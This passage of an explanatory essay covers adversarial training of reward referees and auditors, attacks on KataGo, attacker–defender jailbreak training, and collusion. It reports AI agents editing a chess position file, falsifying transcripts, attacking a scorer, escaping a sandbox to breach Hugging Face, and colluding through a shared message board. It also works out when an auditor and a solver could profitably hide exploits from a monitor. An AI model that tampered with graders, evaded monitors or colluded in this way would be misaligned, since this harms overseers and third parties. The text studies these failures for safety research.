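That decision is the hardest part of all these designs, because many tasks, like that of the tumbling robot, have no ground truth to settle it. Suppose a designer asks for a faster version of a numerical routine, and the referee times it on tables of one size. The policy writes a program that is very fast at that size and slow at every other. This is good engineering if the designer's product uses only that size, but it exploits the test if the product uses many sizes. Examining the program can't settle which it is, because the program is the same in both cases.

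An attacker can show the designer such a program, but it can't supply the label. Two reward models may agree on the program because neither has information about the product. The preference data may contain no similar pair for an auditor to learn from. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that are caused by faults in the preference data or that resemble what people preferred.

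A wrong label also does more damage here than in ordinary training. If the referee learns from wrong labels to treat specialised programs as exploits, the attacker will search for versions that the referee still accepts, and each round will train the referee to reject more of them. The policy will then avoid a good technique, while the referee will look more robust on every measure that uses the same labels.

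The obvious remedy is to ask people to label what the attacker finds. Bukharin and colleagues mention an early proposal to do this and reject it as expensive. Yet their method needs only about 1,000 attacks per round and stops after two rounds, which seems few enough for a company to check by hand. These labels would also be more useful than labels for random responses, because the attacker selects cases that the referee has probably misjudged.

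People can supply such labels only as long as they can see what is wrong or say what they wanted. Kirchner and colleagues found that the sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while its later ones had a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. People judged these solutions less accurately from round to round, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Because the problems were school mathematics with an answer key, the researchers could still identify the wrong solutions after people had begun to miss them.

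## Why adversarial training can miss the equilibrium

Training can fail even when every label is correct and best play in the game leads to the intended behaviour. Models in training make small changes rather than computing best play. Each change would have raised the model's reward against its opponent as it was a moment earlier, but the opponent is changing too. A proof that the equilibrium is good therefore doesn't show that training reaches it.

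### A game in which learning moves away from the equilibrium

Suppose a policy has two exploits available, and a referee divides its attention between them. Let x measure how strongly the policy favours the first exploit over the second, and let y measure the same for the referee's attention. Negative values mean the second exploit is favoured. The referee gains f(x, y) = xy and the policy loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the policy favours neither exploit and the referee divides its attention equally.

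In gradient training, each player moves in the direction that improves its payoff fastest. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players move at once with a step size of 0.1,

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x.

The new squared distance from equilibrium is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)². The terms in xy cancel, which leaves 1.01 × (x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, and after 100 steps the distance itself is about 1.64 times its starting value. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the players circle the equilibrium about one and a half times and end at roughly x = −1.41 and y = −0.85.

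The policy leaves the exploit that the referee is watching, the referee follows, and the policy goes back. Each move is sensible given the opponent's last position, but together the moves lead away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this down, but no step size makes the distance shrink. A thousand steps of 0.01 cover about the same path and increase the distance by 5 percent.

### The experience with image generators

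Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, made such problems familiar. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator's images have the same distribution as real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of 50 percent. In practice, training often circled, as in the xy game, or failed in other ways.

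One side may become so strong that the other stops learning. In the original formulation, the generator tries to lower ln(1 − D) for its fakes, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that a sample is real. The slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's log-odds has size D, so a fake given a 0.1 percent chance of being real produces a learning signal 500 times weaker than one given a 50 percent chance. A generator that falls far behind can therefore hardly learn. Designers usually have the generator raise ln D instead, because this gives the strongest signal when the generator is losing. Debate training without word limits had a similar problem, since a critic that wins every time gives the other player nothing to learn from.

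The generator may also lose variety, a failure called mode collapse. A generator trained on photographs of many animals might produce only one kind of dog because that currently fools the discriminator. Once the discriminator learns to reject the dog, the generator switches to a cat. If the discriminator's new training examples include no fake dogs, it may lose its ability to detect them, and the generator can return to producing them. A referee trained only on recent exploits can lose its ability to detect old ones in the same way.

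### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is useful for studying these failures because the rules determine the winner, so the referee makes no mistakes. Strong Go programs learn mainly through self-play, and they play far better than any human. If an alert opponent were enough to remove weaknesses, these programs should have few left.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. Since the adversary began with random play, its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers switched to stronger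 versions and later gave KataGo more search per move.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, although training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers patched this with a hand-written restriction on passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the attack against the patched program, the resulting adversary used a different exploit.

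In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even with 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

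The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new versions, it started winning again, still using a ring.

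*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence for longer and added two more. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often the ring attack succeeded after the attacker had trained against each version.

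| Version attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

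Retraining did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version 65 percent of the time won 27 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Against the nine-round defender, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 steps but 4 percent at 4,096. Training this new attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender.

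Attackers also found a different kind of exploit, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. The rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, but it worked less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more.

None of these defences meets the practical standard that exploiting an objective should be harder than doing the task. Training the original ring attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

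The weakness has little to do with ordinary playing strength. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start. A month later, Ke Jie, another leading professional, claimed in a livestream that humans could now beat the best programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports no test games, so the claim is weak evidence about current versions, though it resembles what Wang and colleagues demonstrated in 2022.

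### Why skill did not mean low exploitability

A program's exploitability is the difference between the result its most damaging opponent gets against it and the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute this for Go, but any successful attack gives a lower bound. If perfect players would split their games evenly, an attacker that wins 97 percent of its games shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A skill rating averages over the opponents a program usually meets, so a program can be rated very highly even if one unusual opponent beats it almost every time.

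Self-play improves average performance but can leave specific weaknesses, because both players are copies of one network and share its mistakes. If the network misjudges rings of stones, neither copy can attack them well. The mistake then rarely loses a game, so training has almost no examples from which to correct it. Self-play seems to remove only the exploits that the program itself might try, whereas Wang and colleagues had thought it would probably have removed any exploit that was easy to discover.

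KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned a local shortcut for judging whether a group was safe, which fails on large groups. But the transformer also lost to the ring attack, and even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, since playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They infer this by elimination and don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

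In the nine-round experiment, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the next attacker could win with a ring of a slightly different shape or with different stones inside it, which human players see as the same trick and find equally easy to defend against. Training on past exploits can therefore keep a defender from forgetting how to beat them, yet leave it vulnerable to variations on the same idea.

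More rounds might eventually cover enough variations, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is still searching for an exploit.

### What the stabilising methods change

The xy game also shows why some common remedies work. Each run in the table starts at x = 1 and y = 0, a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, and takes 100 steps of size 0.1.

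| Change to training | Final distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 1.64 |
| The referee responds to the policy's next position | about 1 |
| Both players respond to each other's next position | 0.61 |
| Average all the positions visited | 0.26 |
| The referee pays a penalty of y²/2 for leaning | less than 0.01 |
| The policy responds to a slow-moving average of y | about 14 |

Averaging works because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. In finite two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium even if the players' latest moves never settle. A policy gains little by returning to an old exploit if the referee is still trained against it.

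This guarantee assumes exact best replies, which neural networks don't compute. With a constant step size, the average in the xy game also eventually drifts away from the equilibrium, because the players circle it at a growing distance. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, so a faithful implementation has to store old copies and choose among them at random.

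A penalty for leaning gives the referee a definite best position for each x, instead of a reason to lean ever further. Penalties for moving away from a starting model have a similar effect, but they can also move the equilibrium. If the referee's penalty were (y − 1)²/2, for example, the game would settle at x = −1, where the policy permanently favours one exploit.

Giving the players separate learning rates doesn't stop the spiral in this game. With rates a and b, the quantity bx² + ay² grows by a factor of 1 + ab at each step. Separate rates help when the faster player has a definite best reply to each position of the slower one. The faster player can then stay close to that reply, so the slower one in effect commits first, as in a Stackelberg game.

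Adversarial Reward Auditing combines several of these methods. A hacker is trained to fool both a reward model and an auditor. Beigi and colleagues train the auditor on a mix of the hacker's new responses and stored ones that the auditor had missed. They describe this replay buffer as a form of fictitious play that teaches the auditor about the hacker's average past strategy. It matches fictitious play only loosely, because when the buffer is full they remove the responses that the auditor has learned to recognise. If the auditor later stops recognising one of those exploits, the buffer no longer has examples of it for retraining.

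The hacker responds to a slow-moving copy of the auditor. At each update, the copy's new weights are 99.5 percent the previous copy and 0.5 percent the current auditor, so an old copy's share takes 138 updates to halve. This keeps the hacker from reacting to noise in the auditor's updates, but it also means that the hacker responds to old information, which can worsen cycling. In the last row of the table, the policy follows an average that moves a tenth of the way towards y at each step, and the delay makes the spiral much worse.

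Gated updates prevent one side from dominating. After a warm-up, Beigi and colleagues train the auditor only while its average confidence that recent hacker responses are genuine is above 0.5. Otherwise the auditor is winning, and its training pauses so the hacker can catch up. The researchers tried different values for the warm-up and the threshold. For each, they later trained a policy with the auditor's help and measured how often it gamed coding tasks.

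| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker updates per auditor update | 3: 24.1% | 5: 18.4% | 10: 22.2% |
| Confidence needed to update the auditor | 0.4: 22.8% | 0.5: 18.4% | 0.7: 21.0% |
| Share of the old copy kept in the target | 0.990: 21.5% | 0.995: 18.4% | 0.999: 18.9% |
| Warm-up steps | 0: 25.5% | 200: 18.4% | 400: 19.0% |

Poor settings raised gaming by several percentage points, but it always stayed far below the 56.9 percent from ordinary training. None of the tests involved removing the buffer or the slow target altogether, so they don't show whether the method needs either.

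### Leagues of opponents

A league extends averaging by training against a population of opponents instead of one. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included players trained to find weaknesses in its main agents or in the league as a whole. Such players can explore strategies that, like the ring attack in Go, would be poor in general play. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest population methods as a possible way to find and remove such exploits in Go, but neither group tested them.

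The "oversight leagues" proposal applies this to an agent and an evaluator that scores its behaviour. Each trains against the latest version of the other to learn its current tricks, and against a mixture of past versions to avoid forgetting old ones. The evaluator also trains against simulated future versions of the agent, which discourages updates that the agent could easily counter. In the xy game, if only the referee looks ahead in this way, the spiral stops growing but the players get no closer to equilibrium.

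The evaluator gets extra training that the agent doesn't, because the proposal assumes that even a brief lead for the agent could become permanent. One exercise finds the input that the evaluator rates highest, then trains the evaluator to reject it. This assumes that any input with such an extreme score must be fake, which may be wrong if the evaluator is good.

Critics of the proposal point out that many different evaluators would fit the initial human examples, and that competition with the agent doesn't determine which one training produces. Its proposer conceded that competitive pressure might not lead the evaluator all the way to an accurate model of human preferences. A league gives the evaluator more varied opponents, but league training in Go also relies on exact rules for deciding who won.

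### Separate attackers and payoffs that are not zero-sum

Training a language model to resist harmful requests through a zero-sum game can also reward the wrong attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) describes a game between an attacker that rewrites a harmful or harmless request and a defender that answers it. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither helps nor deflects.

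Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one and complies, or mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and deflects. A rewritten request that changes the original meaning always loses to one that keeps it. The judge compares pairs of answers instead of giving each one a score, because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently.

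Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the two players, whereas an earlier method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model in both roles with zero-sum payoffs. They argue that a model able to write attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender, and that sharing weights can make the attacker stop attacking because the defender is learning to refuse.

The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three collections of adversarial prompts against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

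| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam: one model, zero-sum | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| Two models, new payoffs, judge gives scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Two models, new payoffs, judge compares pairs | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

The third row is the closest test of the new payoffs and separate models, though it changes both at once. Together they helped substantially on WildJailbreak but only a little on HarmBench. Most of the remaining improvement came in the last row, where the training algorithm also changed. When the researchers kept that algorithm but went back to individual scores, HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time. When they stopped using a moving average of each model to generate training examples, HarmBench attacks succeeded 19.9 percent of the time. With an attacker that learned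 only the required format, and not how to attack better, attacks succeeded 5.1 percent of the time on HarmBench but 16.6 percent on WildJailbreak.

The results were worse for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Attacks from the DAN collection still succeeded 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent for Self-RedTeam, and compliance with harmless requests in WildJailbreak fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent.

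Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a single equilibrium, because the defender has one best way to answer each prompt, however often the attacker sends it. But their solution lets the answer depend on the original request, which the defender doesn't see. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each, which the attacker controls. Their proof also treats every prompt separately, whereas training a neural network on one prompt changes its answers to others.

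### Keeping the attacker on task

An attacker rewarded only for the defender's answer gets no direct feedback on its own writing. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) added a score for the attacker's prompt in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The judge checks whether the prompt pursues the assigned goal, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. The score is zero if the prompt's format suggests that the attacker itself is answering the harmful request, a common failure in longer conversations. The researchers put this score and the reward for a successful attack on a common scale before combining them, so that neither dominates.

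They also train the attacker alone before the joint game begins. When both players start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. In tests with three random seeds, skipping the attacker's solo training raised the average success rate of HarmBench attacks from 4.9 to 7.1 percent and of WildJailbreak attacks from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, though the WildJailbreak results varied widely between seeds. The tests did not include a version without the prompt score, so the score's contribution is unclear.

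Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced successful HarmBench attacks from 18.8 to 4.7 percent. Training it against a 7-billion-parameter attacker reduced them only to 8.1 percent. Paulus and colleagues also reached 4.7 percent, but they measured 31.6 percent for the untrained model, not 18.8, so the matching results don't show that the two methods work equally well.

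Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request. They think this may explain why DAN attacks, which use other styles, still succeeded 24 percent of the time. Two methods for making the attackers' word choice less predictable did not restore varied strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding attacks that use a new strategy, but a judge would have to decide what counts as new, and the attackers could learn to satisfy that judge with superficial changes.

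## Moves outside the rules: collusion and attacks on the referee

The attackers and defenders in these experiments could only write text for a judge to read. An agent that works on a computer has more options, because the judge, the record of events and the program that adds up the score are software, some of which the agent may be able to access.

Exploiting a referee's judgement means giving it something it misjudges, as when a critic persuades a judge with an invented quotation. The referee works as designed but reaches the wrong verdict. Tampering means changing the referee, the evidence that reaches it or the verdict it gives. An agent can also bypass the referee by getting the right answer in a forbidden way, such as stealing it. A referee that checks only answers will accept the stolen one. Retraining can improve a referee's judgement, but even perfect judgement doesn't help if the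 agent can rewrite the verdict.

Suppose the coding system in the earliest example can also try to alter the auditor's report. Solving the task honestly was worth 3, a reward of 4 for passing minus 1 for effort. Tampering takes effort worth 0.5 and succeeds with probability s, bringing 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It is worth 4s − 0.5, which is more than 3 if s is above 7/8. How often the auditor checks no longer matters, because the system tries to alter the report whether or not the auditor checks. If the system can't solve the task, its honest alternative is worth 0, and tampering is better than that if s is above 1/8.

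In a simple case from 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them, and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to edit the file that stored the position of the pieces so that Stockfish would face a lost game. Other models, such as GPT-4o, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The exact rules of chess did not prevent the cheating, because the referee applied them to a forged position. The study is weaker evidence on whether models would break an explicit rule, since the task was only to win.

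### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

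The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

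The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag by any route other than the specified flaw. But in some tasks the flaw was real and didn't lead to the flag, so the agent had no permitted way to get it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. OpenAI reports missing files only in training tasks in May, although advocates of a right of appeal have described the problem as one of missing files. This matters for their proposal because an agent can easily prove that a file is missing, whereas even experts may struggle to show that nobody can exploit a given flaw.

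OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to have no contact with one another. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July one agent used it to post a request for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. METR counts about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

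Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any task, according to the Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI had not built it and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag.

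METR groups the agents' efforts into three approaches: replacing the program under test with one easier to break, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the grading. The agents built easier versions of many programs but, as far as METR saw, never got the test to use them. They also learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such falsifications, and all those METR found were small trials. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

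OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found falsified output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. METR also can't rule out more skilful falsifications that left no trace.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took control of parts of the company's systems and copied private data and code. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that these doubts very rarely limited what they did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

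### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They hoped to find records of other runs on Hugging Face that would show how it worked. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

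OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Hugging Face also believes they wanted the answers to a test. Hugging Face could see what the agents took but not their reasoning, which METR had but lacked time to classify with close checking. The two motives also overlap, because a record of another run could reveal both a solution and the scoring. Still, METR's account fits the other evidence better. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have helped them little.

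The imagined check deterred agents from the simple cheat, which they didn't trust to succeed, but it also gave them something to attack. An audit changes a player's incentives as the designer wants only if the player can't interfere with the auditor.

Training had probably taught the agents to look for such openings. OpenAI found that in one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social-media post through an interface with no such function, so it took control of the machine to change the time. This kind of probing and the more serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents both became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message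 board on 27 June, during an earlier run of ExploitGym, but decided they did not need to stop it.

Later findings also point to the scoring. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report based on a Fortune article, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't answer received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. In the example above, a penalty of 1 for a failed attempt to tamper would raise the chance of success needed to make tampering worthwhile on an impossible task from 1/8 to 3/10. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty was probably one reason for the behaviour. But ExploitGym was an evaluation, so its scores could influence the agents only because earlier training had taught them to seek high scores.

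California has since sued OpenAI. According to SGGP, citing NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in over 80 cases, but made only 27 of them public. If this is true, the incident was less exceptional than OpenAI suggested when it called it a rare combination of events.

### Why opponents might cooperate

OpenAI had expected the agents on the message board to work alone, not to oppose one another. Debate and auditing depend on a stronger assumption, that one model will expose another. They fail if the two models collude, that is, coordinate against the designer's interests to get more reward than honest checking would bring them.

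Players in a one-shot zero-sum game have no reason to collude, because whatever an agreement gives one player it takes from the other. In Kenton and colleagues' debate game, Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, and their rewards added up to 1. If Bob ignored an error and Alice's reward rose from 0.6 to 0.9, his would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Alice could not make up his loss later, because the game would be over.

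Repeating the game doesn't create a shared gain if both players value future rewards equally, because their totals over all the rounds are still opposed. If they value the future differently, both can gain by trading rewards now for rewards later. Suppose a reward in the next round is worth 50% as much as one now to Alice, and 90% as much to Bob. He lets her win an extra 0.2 now, and she lets him win an extra 0.3 in the next round. The deal is worth 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to her and −0.2 + 0.27 = 0.07 to him. But keeping her side of the deal makes sense for Alice only if she expects to make more deals with him.

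Payoffs that are not strictly opposed make collusion much easier. Suppose a developer wants a solver and an auditor to work as a team, so it rewards both with the test score of the final answer. Honest work scores 2, and an undetected exploit scores 4. If the auditor checks and confirms that the work is honest, it gets an extra 1. If it finds an exploit, the answer scores 0 and the auditor gets 5. The solver's payoff comes first in each cell.

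| | Auditor checks | Auditor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver works honestly** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Solver exploits the tests** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

If they play once, the auditor does better by checking, no matter what the solver does, so the solver works honestly. Both would prefer the lower right cell, but there the auditor could get 5 instead of 4 by reporting the exploit.

If the same two players meet again and again, the solver can reward silence. It exploits the tests for as long as the auditor says nothing, and after the first report it works honestly forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. A silent auditor gets 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. An auditor that reports the exploit gets 5 now and 3 in every later round. Silence is at least as good if

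4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The solver has no reason to break the bargain, because exploiting the tests pays it best while the auditor is silent.

In training, δ depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to later rewards and on how likely the same players are to meet again and remember what happened. If every answer is a separate episode, δ is effectively 0 and this bargain can't hold. If agents work together for days, δ may be close to 1.

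### Shared weights and habits of cooperation

Copies of one model may not need repeated play to collude. If a model plays each role half the time in the game above, it earns an average of 2.5 per round from honest play and 4 from silence. A developer who chooses between versions of the model by their total reward would pick one that colludes, even if the players meet only once. Training that credits each role only with its own reward doesn't favour collusion in this way. But copies can also settle more easily on an unspoken convention, such as a phrase that signals the auditor to stay silent.

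METR faced a related problem in its own investigation. It had far more transcripts than people could read, so it analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

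The agents also cooperated more than the repeated game predicts. A player near its last round has the least reason to keep a bargain, yet agents close to the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks and help only the others. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left. Some volunteers had less to lose because they believed they could no longer pass. One of these still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but agreed after others pressed it.

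OpenAI thinks this behaviour began when models generalised from training in which they share work through an official collaboration tool. If so, changing the payoffs of a game may not be enough to prevent collusion, because the players may already be in the habit of cooperating.

### Breaking the bargain

Training the solver and the auditor separately makes unspoken conventions less likely, but it does not change the payoffs, so two unrelated models could still gain from silence in the game above. They may also be no less inclined to cooperate. Two different OpenAI models used the same message board in July, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised such boards.

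Strictly opposed payoffs remove the shared gain. If the developer drops the team bonus and gives the auditor the negative of the solver's reward, the auditor loses exactly as much by staying silent as the solver gains. The disadvantage, as in debate, is that a critic rewarded this way also gains by attacking good work. The payoffs stay opposed only while the scoring is intact. Two players that can alter the scorer could both give themselves full marks, so they would share an interest in tampering with it.

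In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered the same problem in police officers and inspectors who take bribes. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than a bribe was worth. Suppose an enforcer receives a premium w and is offered a bribe b. If the enforcer takes the bribe, the employer finds out with probability p, and the enforcer loses both. Honesty pays if w is at least (1 − p)(w + b), so the premium must be at least b(1 − p)/p. If b is 2 and p is 10 percent, the premium must be at least 18. Agarwal and colleagues cite this proposal in their work on auditors for AI systems, and give the risk of collusion as a reason for setting the solver's and the auditor's rewards together.

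The simplest way to increase an AI auditor's payoff is to raise its reward for catching an exploit. If this reward is 14 instead of 5, the players can sustain an agreement never to report exploits only if the discount factor δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. But they can instead agree that the solver exploits the tests in every round and the auditor reports it in every third round. The solver then averages 2.67 per round and the auditor 7.33, so both do better than the 2 and 3 they get from honest play. If δ is 0.9, neither gains by breaking this agreement, although an agreement never to report would fail. The designer would see an auditor that regularly catches exploits and would not know that two-thirds of them go unreported.

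Random audits by an outsider make silence riskier. Return to a reward of 5, and suppose that the outsider examines each unreported answer with probability ρ. If it finds an exploit, both players get 0 for that round and go back to honest play for good. The auditor then gains from silence only if

(1 − ρ)(4 + 2δ) ≥ 5.

If ρ is 10 percent, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.78 instead of 0.5. If ρ is above one-sixth, this bargain fails at any discount factor.

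The outsider needs records the players can't alter, and enough time to understand them. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still had to rely on AI analysis it considered unreliable. Checking one in six answers in an ordinary training run at that price would be far too expensive.

Automatic monitoring is cheaper. OpenAI is extending monitors that read agents' private reasoning to its training runs and tests, and it is isolating its test environments with several independent layers of controls. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate was made in hindsight and depends on agents continuing to reason openly. The agents did reason openly in July. METR found that they wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising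 their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If designers based rewards on what the monitors find, agents would have a reason to disguise their reasoning.

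## The case for limiting optimisation instead

Every design so far is based on the assumption that training will search for exploits, and is meant to make that search fail. Some researchers argue that if a system is looking for flaws in its own objective, its designers have already built the wrong system. They think it would be better to avoid creating that search than to build a referee that can withstand it.

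Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued this at length. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Robust grading means scoring plans so accurately that a very capable system could safely search for the highest-scoring plan.

Turner illustrates this with two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first they behave alike, but as the second child gets cleverer he learns the quirks of his mother's judgement. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she thinks a little better of any plan that takes her son near the gym. The first child has no reason to exploit such quirks, because doing so gets no schoolwork done. A stricter mother would make quirks harder for the second child to find, but he would still have a reason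 to look for them.

Turner is 95 percent confident that any grader of real-world plans will give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with the aim, because there are so many possible plans. Nobody has found a safe scoring rule for human values, or even for copying a single strawberry and doing nothing else, which suggests that the problem is grading itself and not just the complexity of human values. Turner compares pairing a system that searches for high scores with a grader that resists it to building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a small refrigerator to cool it.

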